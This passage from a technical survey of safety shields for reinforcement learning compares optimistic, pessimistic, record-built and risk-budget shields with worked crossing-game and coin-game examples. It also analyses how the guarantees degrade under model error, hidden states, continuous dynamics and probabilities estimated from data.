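A shield can still have one strong guarantee together with a weak version of the other. Heck and colleagues define the weak versions as follows:

- Weak safety: at every point in the run, some safe policy could have made all the choices that the shield has let through so far.
- Weak permissiveness: the shield changes a choice only if some unsafe policy could have made the same choices up to that point.

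Their optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have taken the safest actions wherever the run did not go. It keeps a tally of the incurred risk, which is the extra risk that the agent has taken along the observed path:

incurred risk = Σ *P*ₖ · (risk(*s*ₖ, *d*ₖ) − V(*s*ₖ)), summed over all choices so far, including the proposed one

Here *s*ₖ is the state at step *k*, *d*ₖ is the agent's choice there, and *P*ₖ is the probability of following the observed path as far as *s*ₖ. If *d*ₖ is a mixture of actions, its risk is the weighted average of the actions' risks. The shield accepts a choice if the incurred risk is at most ν − V(*s*₀), the part of the limit left after subtracting the unavoidable risk.

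If the other driver always pushes, the crossing game becomes an MDP and the shield can handle it. With a limit of 0.10, the incurred risk is 0.05 for one cut and 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0975 for two. A third cut would raise the risk to about 0.143, so the shield blocks it. Blocking the third cut is correct because the vehicle takes all its risks along a single path.

The coin game has two such paths. At *L*, choosing "risky" gives an incurred risk of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, which is within the limit. The same is true at *R*, so the optimistic shield allows a total risk of 0.1. The gap is much larger if a 20-sided die replaces the coin and "risky" always causes a crash. The incurred risk for each result is then 1/20 = 0.05, so the shield allows "risky" after every result, and an agent can crash with probability 1 under a limit of 0.05. The shield still meets the definition of weak safety, since an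 agent that chose "risky" after only one of the 20 results would be safe.

In return, the optimistic shield has strong permissiveness. A policy's total extra risk is the sum of the risk it adds on each path, and none of these amounts is negative. The risk incurred on any one path therefore cannot exceed the total, which is within the limit for a safe policy.

The pessimistic shield makes the opposite assumption, that the agent would have taken the most dangerous actions wherever the run did not go. It tracks incurred safety, which measures how far the agent's choices have lowered the highest possible crash probability. The formula has the same form as before:

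incurred safety = Σ *P*ₖ · (V_max(*s*ₖ) − risk_max(*s*ₖ, *d*ₖ))

V_max(*s*) is the crash probability from *s* under the most dangerous policy, and risk_max is computed as if the agent follows that policy after its current choice. The shield accepts any choice for which the incurred safety is at least V_max(*s*₀) − ν, and otherwise allows only the safest actions.

Suppose a vehicle starts by choosing between a motorway and a side road. The most reckless driving causes a crash with probability 0.5 on the motorway and 0.04 on the side road. If the limit on the crash probability is 0.05, the vehicle needs an incurred safety of 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45. Taking the side road gives it 0.5 − 0.04 = 0.46, so the shield allows any action from then on.

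This shield has strong safety and weak permissiveness, but it can be very strict. In the coin game, it blocks "risky" at both *L* and *R*, because it assumes that the agent would also have taken the risk on the other side. In the crossing game, it blocks every cut for any limit below 1, because a vehicle that has just cut could keep cutting until it crashed.

Both shields need little computation to run, because they only update a running total. They also have stronger theoretical guarantees than the relative threshold shield by Jansen and colleagues, which compares each action's risk with the lowest available one. Heck and colleagues prove that this shield can lack even the weak guarantees. Suppose the limit is 0.05 and the shield allows actions up to twice as risky as the safest. If the safest action has a risk of 0.05, the shield also allows one with a risk of 0.1, and no policy can meet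 the limit after taking it. If the safest action has no risk, the shield blocks an action with a risk of 0.05, even in a game where this is the only danger and every policy meets the limit.

### Choosing which risks to allow

The pessimistic shield gives up more freedom than strong safety requires. In the coin game, a shield could accept "risky" at *L* and block it at *R*. Heck and colleagues call a strongly safe shield saturated if no strongly safe shield allows everything it allows and more. Accepting "risky" only at *L* is one saturated shield, and accepting it only at *R* is another. There are also mixtures between them. For any *p* from 0 to 1, the shield can accept "risky" with probability up to *p* at *L* and up to 1 − *p* at *R*, for a total risk of at most 0.05. (The published formula restricts the safe action on one side instead of the risky one, which looks like a slip.)

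Every MDP has a saturated shield, but it may have many, and none of them is the best for every agent. Dräger and colleagues would use penalties to decide between them. Heck and colleagues instead use records of what the agent has tried to do:

1. Start with a shield that accepts only the safest actions.
2. Take the next recorded choice, together with the history that led to it. Compute the highest crash probability that any agent could reach if the shield accepted this choice as well.
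3. Add the choice to the shield if this probability is at most ν, and otherwise leave it out.

The shield is strongly safe at every stage, and it treats all the recorded choices as some saturated shield would. The order of the records determines which saturated shield it approaches. In the coin game, the first "risky" choice recorded uses up the whole limit.

The shield can also be built online, while the agent runs, but then it may change only between episodes. Suppose it could change during an episode of the coin game. If the coin lands on *L* and the agent proposes "risky", the shield adds this choice because it has added nothing at *R*. If the coin lands on *R* instead, the shield adds "risky" there because it has added nothing at *L*. The agent can therefore take the risk wherever the coin lands, which gives a crash probability of 0.1. Changing the shield only between episodes avoids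 this, because the side where "risky" is allowed is then fixed before the coin is tossed.

### Testing the shields

Heck and colleagues tested a prototype on four models: a corridor with slippery cells and a pit, a device that must serve requests before its battery runs out, and two drone delivery grids. In each, they used a greedy agent that ignored safety, a timid one that had learned to prefer safe choices, and one that acted at random.

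The table gives results for the greedy agent with a limit of 0.2. In the shield columns, the first number is the probability of failure and the second is the share of the agent's choices that the shield accepted. The "strict" shield allows only the safest actions, and the "threshold" shield limits how much risk an action may add. "Built from records" is the method described above, using a million recorded steps. "Memoryless" is a version of it that decides from the current state alone.

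| Model | States | No shield | Strict | Threshold | Built from records | Memoryless |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corridor | 15 | 0.125 | 0 / 2% | 0.125 / 74% | 0.125 / 97% | 0.125 / 74% |
| Battery | 797 | 0.479 | 0 / 77% | 0.479 / 100% | 0.097 / 91% | 0.155 / 92% |
| Small drone grid | 1,859 | 0.240 | 0 / 21% | 0.240 / 100% | 0.200 / 66% | 0.054 / 24% |
| Large drone grid | about 87,000 | 0.912 | 0 / 16% | 0.139 / 92% | 0.200 / 74% | 0 / 16% |

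The threshold shield exceeded the limit in two of the four models. On the large drone grid it stayed within the limit and accepted more choices than any of the safe shields, so a threshold can work well if it happens to suit the model. Heck and colleagues observe that the threshold shield often behaved either like the strict shield or as if there were no shield.

The pessimistic shield accepted about as few choices as the strict one in every test. The optimistic shield accepted nearly every choice in most tests, and it let the greedy agent on the large drone grid fail with probability 0.586 when the limit was 0.2. These two shields have clean theoretical guarantees but were therefore of little practical use here. The shields built from records used most of the permitted risk in several cases without exceeding it.

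Building a shield online usually reduced permissiveness only slightly. The loss was larger for the greedy agent on the small drone grid, where the online shield accepted 54% of choices instead of 66%. With the random agent on the same grid, the shield that used full histories was no more permissive than the strict one, even after a million recorded steps, while the memoryless version rose from 72% to 81% at the limit of 0.2. This is probably because a random agent rarely repeats a history, so what the shield accepts after one history seldom applies again.

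The online shield handled between 700 and 1,800 choices per second, compared with 2,200 to 2,900 for the strict shield. The shields built from records needed up to about 430 megabytes of memory. Longer episodes also slowed the online shield, which on the small drone grid fell from 2,200 choices per second with 10-step episodes to 300 with 200-step episodes. These experiments measure how many of an existing agent's choices a shield accepts, so they don't show whether an agent that learns behind such a shield earns more reward.

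### Carrying a risk budget

A history doesn't show what the agent would have done if a random outcome had been different, but the agent can commit in advance to what it would do after each outcome. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues make this possible by giving the agent a risk budget, the probability of failure permitted for the rest of the run. Their construction assumes an MDP with known safety-relevant transition probabilities.

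The shield stores a budget *b* alongside the current state *s*. At the start, *b* equals the limit for the whole run. When the agent chooses an action *a*, it also assigns a budget *b*(*s′*) to each possible next state *s′*, before chance decides which one comes up. The shield accepts this if two conditions hold:

- Σ δ(*s*, *a*)(*s′*) · *b*(*s′*) ≤ *b*, summed over the possible next states, so the new budgets are on average no larger than the old one.
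- *b*(*s′*) ≥ V(*s′*) for every possible next state, so no state receives less than its lowest achievable risk.

An unsafe state has V = 1, so the agent must assign it a budget of 1. This limits the risk of the whole run, because the average budget over all possible runs never rises. If the budget starts at 0.10, at most a tenth of runs can crash, since every crashed run has a budget of 1 and a larger share would push the average above 0.10.

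The condition on V ensures that the agent's budget always covers at least the safest action, so the agent never gets stuck and the shield needs no fallback. This works only if the computed value of V is not too low. If the shield used a 10-step horizon for the tunnel, an agent with a budget of 0 could enter it and then have no action that its budget covers. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore use an upper bound on V, computed with certified error bounds.

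In the crossing game with a budget of 0.10, suppose again that the other driver always pushes. The cut and the driver's reply count as one step here. The crash has probability 0.05 and needs a budget of 1, so it uses 0.05 of the current budget. The remaining 0.05 goes to *h*, which the vehicle reaches with probability 0.95.

| Visit to *h* | Budget on arrival | Budget if the vehicle cuts and survives |
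| --- | --- | --- |
| first | 0.10 | (0.10 − 0.05) / 0.95 = 0.0526 |
| second | 0.0526 | (0.0526 − 0.05) / 0.95 = 0.0028 |
| third | 0.0028 | cannot afford another cut |

The vehicle can therefore cut twice, as with the optimistic shield. The budget after one cut is slightly more than 0.05 because it applies only to the runs in which the vehicle survived. Because the agent can mix actions, it can use the remaining 0.0028 by cutting a third time with probability 0.055 and taking the detour otherwise, which brings the total risk to exactly 0.10.

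In the coin game, the agent divides its budget of 0.05 before the coin lands. It can assign 0.1 to *L* and 0 to *R*, which permits "risky" only at *L*, or it can do the reverse. If it assigns 0.05 to each, it can choose "risky" with probability 0.5 at either one.

This doesn't contradict the impossibility result by Heck and colleagues, because their shield receives only the history and the proposed choice. An agent that plans to take the risk only at *L* now announces something different from one that plans to take it only at *R*, and no announcement covers taking it at both.

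Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that if the shield uses the exact value of V, the best policy it allows earns as much reward as the best of all safe policies. If the shield uses an upper bound on V instead, the loss in reward shrinks to 0 as the bound becomes more accurate, provided that some policy has a risk strictly below the limit.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) extends budgets to models with uncertain probabilities. When the shield runs on a safety abstraction, the limit on risk always carries over to the full model, but the paper's proof that the agent loses no reward requires that the history of the abstraction determines the full history. A Pac-Man model that leaves out the dots can meet this condition, because the player's path determines which dots are gone. It would not meet the condition if new dots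 appeared at random.

### What a budget costs

The shield now needs memory, because the same action in the same state can be acceptable on one visit and not on the next. The agent has to observe its budget as well as the state. Since the budget can be any number in a range, even a small game has infinitely many combinations of state and budget. The agent also has to choose a budget for every possible next state, which makes each decision larger.

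Hamel-De le Court and colleagues warn that this can slow learning. They report that in tests on six tasks, with risk limits from 0.001 to 0.05, the shielded agent stayed safe throughout training. On most tasks it learned slightly more slowly than an unshielded agent. It learned much more slowly on two tasks where it had to cross or go around lava, because an agent that ignores the danger can go straight. Two other learning algorithms designed for constraints also seemed to learn the safety limits, but neither found a good policy for every task. The largest test was a version of Pac-Man with one ghost and more than 100,000 states after leaving out the coins, so the method is not restricted to tiny models.

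A poor division of the budget is still safe but can lose most of the reward. Suppose "risky" earns 10 at *L* and 1 at *R* in the coin game, and "careful" earns nothing. An agent earns 5 on average if it assigns the whole budget to *L*, 2.75 if it divides the budget equally, and 0.5 if it assigns the whole budget to *R*. The agent has to learn which division is best as well as what to do in each state.

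Researchers have not fully solved this problem. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues use a heuristic to choose the budgets in their experiments. *ProSh* (2025) adapts budgets to agents that have no model and estimate the risk while they learn, so its guarantee depends on the accuracy of the estimate. Its theory focuses on deterministic environments, where each action has only one possible next state and the budget does not need to be divided. *ProSh* suggests that an agent could learn a function to guide the division when there are several possible next states.

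These announcements also make budgets harder to add to an existing controller. A threshold shield can check the actions of any finished policy, but such a policy does not specify how to divide a budget. An engineer could fix the division in advance, for example by assigning the whole budget to *L*. The shield would still limit the risk of the whole run, but it would block safe policies that take their risk at *R*.

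In games with an opponent, the opponent's move also affects how much of the budget is left. The argument about average budgets still works if the new budgets meet the shield's conditions for each move the opponent could make. In the crossing game, a budget of 0.10 falls to 0.0526 after the vehicle survives a push, but only to (0.10 − 0.01) / 0.99, or about 0.091, after it survives a yield. The vehicle can cut as long as its budget is at least 0.05, which covers the worst reply. Against a driver who always yields, it can cut six times instead of twice. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues leave a full treatment of stochastic games to future work.

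## What remains of the guarantee when the model is wrong

Every guarantee so far is a theorem about a model. A shield that keeps the crash probability below 0.05 in the crossing game does the same for a real vehicle at a real junction only if five premises hold:

- Every transition that can happen in the world is in the model.
- The model gives each transition its real probability.
- The opponent can do nothing that the model rules out.
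- The state that the shield looks up is the state the world is in.
- The agent acts only through the shield.

Papers on shielding state some of the guarantee's premises openly. Alshiekh and colleagues, for example, assume that an MDP can model the environment and that someone has already built an abstraction of it. No computation on the model can show that a particular road or water tank satisfies such premises. But not every guarantee needs every premise, and some errors weaken a guarantee much less than others.

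### Wrong probabilities

If the model has the right transition graph but the wrong probabilities, strict safety still holds because the largest safe multi-strategy depends only on which transitions are possible. For example, a vehicle that never cuts is safe whether a push causes a crash with probability 0.05 or 0.5.

Shields that allow some risk depend on the model's probabilities. If a push causes a crash with probability 0.08 instead of the modelled 0.05, a threshold shield with a limit of 0.05 still allows "cut". Repeated cuts can increase the error. Against a driver who always pushes, the probability of a crash over ten cuts is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%, instead of the 40% that the model predicts. A risk budget fails in the same way. With a limit of 0.10, it lets the vehicle cut twice, but the true probability of a crash over two cuts is 0.154.

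Over a fixed number of steps, there is a limit to how far such an error can spread. It depends on the total variation distance between the modelled and the real distribution of the next state, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of outcomes. For "push" this distance is 0.03. Suppose that it is at most η for every state and action. Now fix a strategy for the controller and one for the opponent, and imagine the model and the world running side by side:

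1. Both runs start in the same state with the same history, so the strategies choose the same action in both. (If a strategy randomises, both runs use the same random draw.)
2. Two distributions at distance η have at least 1 − η of their probability in common. It is therefore possible to draw the two next states together so that they are equal with probability at least 1 − η, while each state still follows its own distribution.
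3. As long as the runs have agreed at every step, the same argument applies to the next one. After *n* random steps, they still agree with probability at least (1 − η)ⁿ.
4. If they agree, either both have reached an unsafe state or neither has. Only runs that have separated can make the two failure probabilities differ.

The probability of failure within *n* random steps therefore changes by at most 1 − (1 − η)ⁿ. For ten cuts the bound is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or 26 percentage points, and the actual change was 16. The moves from *h* to *e* don't count toward *n*, because their outcome is certain and the model's probability for it is correct. The bound can't be improved without more information. If the model assigns no risk to an action that causes a crash with probability η each time, repeating the action *n* times reaches the bound exactly.

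A designer who knows η can subtract the bound from the threshold, but even a small η can use up the whole threshold. With ten random steps and a threshold of 0.05, η can be at most about 0.005, and at that value the shield can allow only actions with a computed risk of 0.

### Runs without a time limit

As *n* grows, the bound rises to 1 and becomes useless. Chatterjee (2011), in *Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games*, proves one that doesn't depend on the length of the run. It applies to games that are structurally equivalent, which means that they have the same transition graph and differ only in the probabilities. Let *d* be the largest difference between a modelled and a real transition probability, *p* the smallest positive probability in the model, and *N* the number of states. For any parity objective, including the objective of avoiding unsafe states, the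 values of the two games then differ by at most

(1 + *d*/*p*)²ᴺ − 1

This bound shrinks to 0 as *d* does, so a small enough error always has a small effect, but the error may have to be tiny. In the crossing game, *p* is 0.01, *N* is 4 and *d* is 0.03, so the bound is 4⁸ − 1 = 65,535, which is useless because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. To bring the bound down to 0.05, *d* would have to be about 0.00006. With *d* at 0.03, V(*h*) stays at 0 and V(*e*) rises only from 0.05 to 0.08. Chatterjee also gives an example in which the value changes in proportion to the number of states, so for small errors no general bound can grow more slowly than linearly with the number of states.

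He also proves that a memoryless deterministic strategy that is optimal in the model stays close to optimal in the real world if the model's error is small enough. This result covers single strategies, but a shield allows many. His bound on values still applies to a memoryless multi-strategy if we delete the actions it forbids and let the opponent choose among the controller's remaining actions. The value of this new game is that of the most dangerous strategy the shield allows, and model error can change it by no more than his bound.

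None of this works if the model's graph differs from the real system's. In Chatterjee's example, the model can never leave a certain state, but the real system leaves it with probability ε at each step. For any ε > 0, the probability of ever leaving is 0 in the model and 1 in the real system. The crossing game with waiting has the same problem if the model treats "wait" as safe but another car hits the waiting vehicle once in a million waits. A vehicle that waits forever then crashes with probability 1. The probability of a crash is about 0.1% after a thousand waits and 99.3% after five million.

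Experiments can turn out better than these worst cases. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) reports that its shield coped with differences between simulation and reality in grid worlds without extra training. This is encouraging, but tests in a few grid worlds cannot show what happens when the model is wrong about a transition that is critical to safety.

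### Missing transitions

A missing transition does the most harm when it belongs to the action the shield relies on for safety. Suppose the detour, which is safe in the model, actually causes a crash with probability 0.02.

| Action at *h* | Computed risk | Real risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| detour | 0 | 0.02 |
| cut | 0.05 | 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.069 |

A stricter threshold doesn't help, because a computed risk of 0 passes every threshold. A relative threshold allows the detour because it ranks as the safest action, and even a risk budget of 0 allows it. If the shield needs a fallback at *h*, it also uses the detour. All these safeguards use the same table of risks, so none of them can reveal an error in it. With the right model, an engineer who set a threshold of 0.01 would discover that no action at *h* meets it.

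The bound for a fixed number of steps still holds, since its derivation does not depend on the graph being right. A single detour adds at most 0.02. But a designer who doesn't know about a transition is unlikely to have included it in η.

Extra transitions in the model are much less dangerous than missing ones. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, prove that a shield for avoiding unsafe states remains correct if the model contains every real transition, even if it also contains some that never happen. An engineer who is unsure about a transition can therefore include it, but doing so can reduce the number of actions the shield allows. Once the model includes a possible crash on the detour, *h* has no strictly safe action left, and no shield can guarantee strict safety for a vehicle that starts there.

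When the shield must also keep a goal within reach, superfluous transitions, which exist only in the model, can break the guarantee. If such a transition is the only route to the goal, the shield would let the agent enter a dead end. Carr and colleagues therefore require the exact graph in this case.

### What the opponent may do

A game assigns no probabilities to the opponent's choices, so its guarantee covers many environments. An environment is permitted if it makes only modelled moves on the opponent's turns and random outcomes then follow the modelled probabilities. It may choose its moves at random and base them on the whole history.

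In the game, each environment that the model permits is a strategy π of the opponent. A sound multi-strategy meets its limit for every compliant strategy σ and every π, so it meets the limit in every permitted environment. The computed risk of a single action is also an upper bound, because the safest strategy fails from state *s* with probability at most V(*s*) against every π, including the one that describes the real environment.

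The safety guarantee holds whether the other driver is careless, malicious, or studies the vehicle and adapts to it. A driver who learns would undermine the proof that the agent's own learning converges, but not the safety guarantee. The guarantee also covers a move that isn't in the model, provided its outcome is a mixture of modelled outcomes. Suppose "yield" causes a crash with probability 0.01 and "push" with probability 0.05. A half-hearted push that causes a crash with probability 0.03 then has the same effect as tossing a fair coin to choose between them. A harder push with a crash probability of 0.08 is outside the guarantee, because no mixture of 0.01 and 0.05 gives 0.08.

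Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues prove a matching result for robust MDPs, in which the modeller gives a set of possible probabilities for each transition instead of one number. If the sets contain the real probabilities, every policy their shield allows stays within the risk limit in the real environment.

An MDP needs a fixed probability for each of the driver's actions. Suppose the model gives a push a probability of 20%. The risk of "cut" is then 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.018, so a shield with a threshold of 0.02 allows it. A shield computed for the game would block it, because the game uses the worst-case risk, 0.05. If the driver actually pushes every time, each cut the MDP shield allows has a risk two and a half times the threshold, and the probability of a crash over ten cuts is 40% instead of the predicted 17%.

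The wider guarantee reduces the number of allowed actions. If an MDP describes one of the environments that a game permits, each action's risk in the game is at least as high as in the MDP. At the same threshold, the game shield therefore never allows an action that the MDP shield blocks, except through a fallback. In the crossing game, a vehicle with the game shield always takes the detour and earns no reward, even if the driver does push only one time in five and cutting would have been acceptable.

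The modeller can also let the opponent decide random events. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, suggest this as a way to get worst-case guarantees that hold "regardless of environment behaviour". In the crossing game, an opponent who could pick the result of a push would always pick the crash, so "cut" would have a risk of 1. The quoted phrase is too strong if taken literally, because the guarantee covers only behaviour included in the game. If the game includes only two cars, the guarantee does not cover a pedestrian on the detour.

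A shield can also make worst-case assumptions without stopping the agent from learning its task quickly. In one grid world by Pranger and Könighofer, an agent had to reach a goal while another figure walked a fixed patrol route. The shield treated this figure as an opponent and permitted no risk of capture. The shielded agents, averaged over five runs, still learned quickly to reach the goal, while the patrol kept catching the unshielded agents throughout training.

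### Looking up the wrong state

A shield finds its allowed actions by looking up the current state, so even with a perfect model it can allow unsafe actions if it looks up the wrong state. One cause is an abstraction that leaves out something relevant. Suppose a push causes a crash with probability 0.02 on a dry road and 0.08 on ice, and the abstract model ignores the weather. If an engineer enters the average, 0.05, a shield with a threshold of 0.05 allows cutting on ice. If the engineer lets the opponent choose the weather instead, the risk is 0.08 and the shield blocks "cut" in both conditions. This is stricter than necessary on a dry road, but the covering argument now applies. An abstraction can safely group states together if the abstract model includes all the behavior possible from each of them.

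The software that connects the shield to the agent can cause the same error. In the Python library by Pranger and Könighofer, the user usually has to write a function that turns each observation into a state of the abstract model. If this function rounds a distance to the wrong cell, the shield works correctly but applies the rules for the wrong state.

### Hidden states

When the whole state can't be observed, Carr and colleagues have the shield track the set of states the system might be in. This set initially contains every possible starting state. After each action and observation, the shield keeps only the possible successors of states in the old set that fit the observation. It allows an action only if safety is still achievable from every set that could come next.

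A robot in fog may know only that it is in cell 3 or cell 4 of a corridor. Moving east is safe from cell 3 but hits an obstacle from cell 4, so the shield blocks the move. If the robot scans its surroundings and rules out cell 4, the shield allows it. Similarly, in one simulated world where a robot had to escape from a faster one, the shield at one point blocked the moves south and east, and the robot scanned the grid instead.

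Like other shields for strict safety, this one needs no probabilities, so a single very unlikely state in the set of possible current states can be enough to block an action. But the starting states, the transition graph, and the observations that each state can produce must all be specified correctly. If the real state ever drops out of the set of possible current states, the shield will from then on allow or block actions based on states the system is not in.

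Finding a safe strategy in such models can take exponential time, but Carr and colleagues computed each shield within a few minutes for six grid worlds, one of which had 4,232 states. They then trained agents over 5,000 episodes. Averaged over the six worlds, agents without a shield broke the safety requirement 3,153 times during training and 1,023 times afterwards, while shielded agents never broke it. Unshielded agents still made unsafe choices when they were given the set of possible states. The shielded agents' results confirm that the method works as proved, but they don't test its premises, because the simulated worlds had exactly the transition graphs used to compute the shields.

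The shield also keeps agents out of dead ends, but it doesn't lead them to the goal. In the escape world, a robot that chose at random among the allowed actions escaped in only 8% of episodes, compared with about 1% without a shield. An agent that keeps trying every allowed action is certain to reach the goal eventually, but it could take any length of time.

### Continuous systems

The positions and speeds of real vehicles and machines can take infinitely many values. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) builds shields for hybrid systems, which combine continuous movement with sudden changes. Its main example is a ball that a player has to keep bouncing. Every 0.1 seconds the player decides whether to hit the ball, and a hit works only when the ball is at least 4 metres high. The ball loses a random amount of speed at each bounce, and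 the player fails if the ball comes to rest.

The method divides all combinations of height and speed into small squares, each of which is one state of a game. The game has a transition from one square to another if some point in the first can lead to some point in the second. The opponent chooses among the possible next squares, and the algorithm for the largest safe multi-strategy then computes the shield. Brorholt and colleagues prove that this shield is safe for the continuous system as long as the game contains every such transition. Because the opponent may pick the worst point in each square, larger squares make the shield stricter.

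Finding all the transitions is difficult, and for some systems no algorithm can do it exactly. Brorholt and colleagues therefore place a grid of sample points in each square, simulate the system from each point for one period, and record the squares where the simulations end. When the outcome is partly random, they can simulate the worst case, such as the bounce that loses the most speed. This procedure can miss transitions, and a shield cannot detect that error. The alternative is the program JuliaReach, which computes a set of squares that includes every reachable one and possibly others.

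To test the shields, Brorholt and colleagues had an agent choose actions at random behind each one for a million episodes.

| Size of squares | How they found the transitions | Time | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 2 × 2 sample points | 1 min 50 s | unsafe run found |
| 0.02 | 4 × 4 sample points | 2 min 14 s | no unsafe run |
| 0.01 | 4 × 4 sample points | 19 min | no unsafe run |
| 0.01 | JuliaReach, time step 0.002 | 24 h 30 min | start classified as unsafe |
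| 0.01 | JuliaReach, time step 0.001 | 41 h 5 min | safe by construction |

Sampling was about 130 times faster at the same resolution, and the shields from the two methods largely agreed. The shield based on JuliaReach comes with a proof, while the sampled one has only statistical evidence. If a million runs produce no failure, we can be 99% confident that fewer than about 5 runs in a million fail. Brorholt and colleagues report a bound of 5 in a million for most of their systems but 1 in a million for the ball, which would take more runs than they describe. These bounds apply only to the agent tested. The tests used a random agent because a trained one may avoid danger by itself and so test the shield less. Still, an agent that earns more reward by staying close to the limit could spend its time in squares that a random agent rarely visits.

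A voltage converter in the same study shows that passing a test may reveal little about whether the model is right. With squares of size 0.05, two sample points per dimension produced a shield that passed the test. With three or four points, the algorithm found no safe strategy from the starting state. With smaller squares, every sample size produced a shield that passed. The larger squares probably made the game too pessimistic, and the two-point sample probably missed some of the transitions responsible. These two errors would have cancelled out, so the test could not reveal either.

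### Actions that bypass the shield

A guarantee for compliant strategies does not cover an agent that can act without the shield, which researchers sometimes allow on purpose. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) use shields that are very strict at first because they are based on little information about the environment. To stop such a shield from preventing all learning, they let the agent ignore it with probability 0.05 at each step and pick any action at random. In the crossing game with waiting, this agent would cut on one in 60 visits to *h*, whatever the threshold.

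Removing the shield after training leaves a larger gap of the same kind in the guarantee. When Carr and colleagues switched it off abruptly after 1,000 episodes, their agents broke the safety requirement 1,867 times during the rest of training and 502 times afterwards. When they phased it out, the numbers fell to 27 and 5, so the agents had evidently learned much of what the shield enforced.

The agent can also execute a different action from the one the shield approved. The grid worlds by Pranger and Könighofer include "sticky" actions, which the agent sometimes repeats unintentionally, as a machine with imprecise controls might. Their models treat the repetition as a random event, so the shield accounts for it. A model that leaves it out lacks the transitions these repetitions cause.

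### What monitoring can detect

A monitor that compares events with the model while the system runs can catch some of these errors. The easiest errors to catch are those revealed by an event the model rules out, since one such event proves the model wrong. An engineer can program the system to stop or call for help when this happens. A shield for hidden states already includes this check because it tracks the set of possible states. If none of them fits the latest observation, the set becomes empty, which shows that some assumption is wrong.

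However, the first observed event that is impossible under the model may be the accident itself. If the detour causes a crash with probability 0.02, a monitor detects nothing unusual until the vehicle crashes. There is a 13% chance of completing a hundred detours without a crash. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues point out that even a long record without accidents doesn't prove that a transition is absent, unless one assumes a minimum probability for every transition that exists.

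Wrong probabilities take longer to detect because no single event contradicts them. Suppose a monitor must distinguish a true crash probability of 0.08 from the modelled 0.05. A standard statistical test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing the error needs roughly 380 pushes. About 30 crashes would occur in that time, so the test is practical in a simulator but not on a road.

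Harmless events are far more useful to a monitor. If an MDP gives a push a probability of 0.2, three pushes in a row have a probability of 0.008, so a monitor could raise the alarm after three cuts. By then, there is a 14% chance that the vehicle has crashed. Once the monitor finds a discrepancy, the system can also correct its model. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (Tappler et al., 2022) describes an earlier method that updates the transition probabilities from observed behaviour and computes a new shield at regular intervals. This works for drivers with stable habits. But a driver who yields a hundred times and then starts to push gives no warning, and only a shield computed for the game allows for that from the start.

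Some errors produce no evidence that a monitor could use. In the hot-water tank example by Alshiekh and colleagues, the level can stay constant whether the valve is open (if 1 litre flows in and 1 flows out per second) or closed (if nothing flows out). If the level sensor gets stuck at 50 litres, every reading is still consistent with the game, which contains no probabilities that could make a constant level suspicious. The shield therefore does not intervene while the tank overflows or runs dry. Only information from outside the model, such as readings from a second sensor, would reveal the fault.

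## Shields computed from estimated probabilities

Most models use probabilities estimated from data, and a shield that treats an estimate as exact can fail completely. Suppose an engineer watches 20 pushes in the crossing game and sees no crash. If each push causes a crash with probability 0.05, a run of 20 pushes without a crash happens 36% of the time. The observed frequency is 0, so a shield computed from it treats "cut" as risk-free and allows it on every visit, whatever the threshold or risk budget. The engineer can avoid this by giving the shield a range of probabilities for each transition instead of a single number.

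### From samples to intervals

Suppose the engineer tries an action *n* times in some state and reaches a particular next state *k* times. The Clopper-Pearson interval contains the probabilities that fit this record reasonably well. At its upper end, *k* or fewer such outcomes would have a probability of only τ/2. At its lower end, *k* or more would. Whatever the true probability is, the interval misses it with probability at most τ, the error level. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, who build shields from such intervals, compute the two ends from the beta distribution:

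lower end = Beta⁻¹(τ/2; *k*, *n* − *k* + 1)

upper end = Beta⁻¹(1 − τ/2; *k* + 1, *n* − *k*)

Here Beta⁻¹(*x*; *a*, *b*) is the *x*-quantile of the beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b*. The lower end is 0 if *k* = 0, and the upper end is 1 if *k* = *n*.

If none of the *n* trials ends in a crash, the upper end *u* satisfies (1 − *u*)ⁿ = τ/2. With 100 trials and τ = 0.05, this gives *u* = 0.036. To bring *u* down to 0.01, the engineer needs 368 trials without a crash.

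The shield depends on the intervals for all of a model's transitions being correct at once. If each of ψ intervals is wrong with probability at most τ, the probability that at least one is wrong is at most ψτ. To keep this below 0.05 with 10,000 transitions, τ must fall to 0.000005, and certifying that an action's crash probability is at most 0.01 then takes 1,284 crash-free trials. With 4 million transitions it would take 1,880, so the total number of trials depends much less on the number of transitions than on the number of actions to test. Testing every action 1,284 times in a model with 1,000 states and four actions per state takes more than 5 million trials.

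The resulting guarantee combines the chance of misleading data with the chance of an accident. If all the intervals are right with probability at least 0.95, and the shield limits the crash probability to 0.01 when they are, then a run crashes with probability at most 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06. Repeating the run does not average out the risk from misleading data, because such data affect every run that uses the same shield.

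Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use a simpler interval based on Hoeffding's inequality. It extends the same distance η on both sides of the estimate, cut off where it would leave the range of possible probabilities:

η = √( ln(2/τ) / (2*n*) )

With 100 trials and τ = 0.05, η is 0.136, almost four times the Clopper-Pearson bound when none of the trials ends in a crash. Reducing η to 0.01 takes 18,445 trials, while the Clopper-Pearson bound reaches 0.01 after 368 trials without a crash. Galesloot and colleagues choose the formula for η because it is simple, and note that other methods can give tighter intervals.

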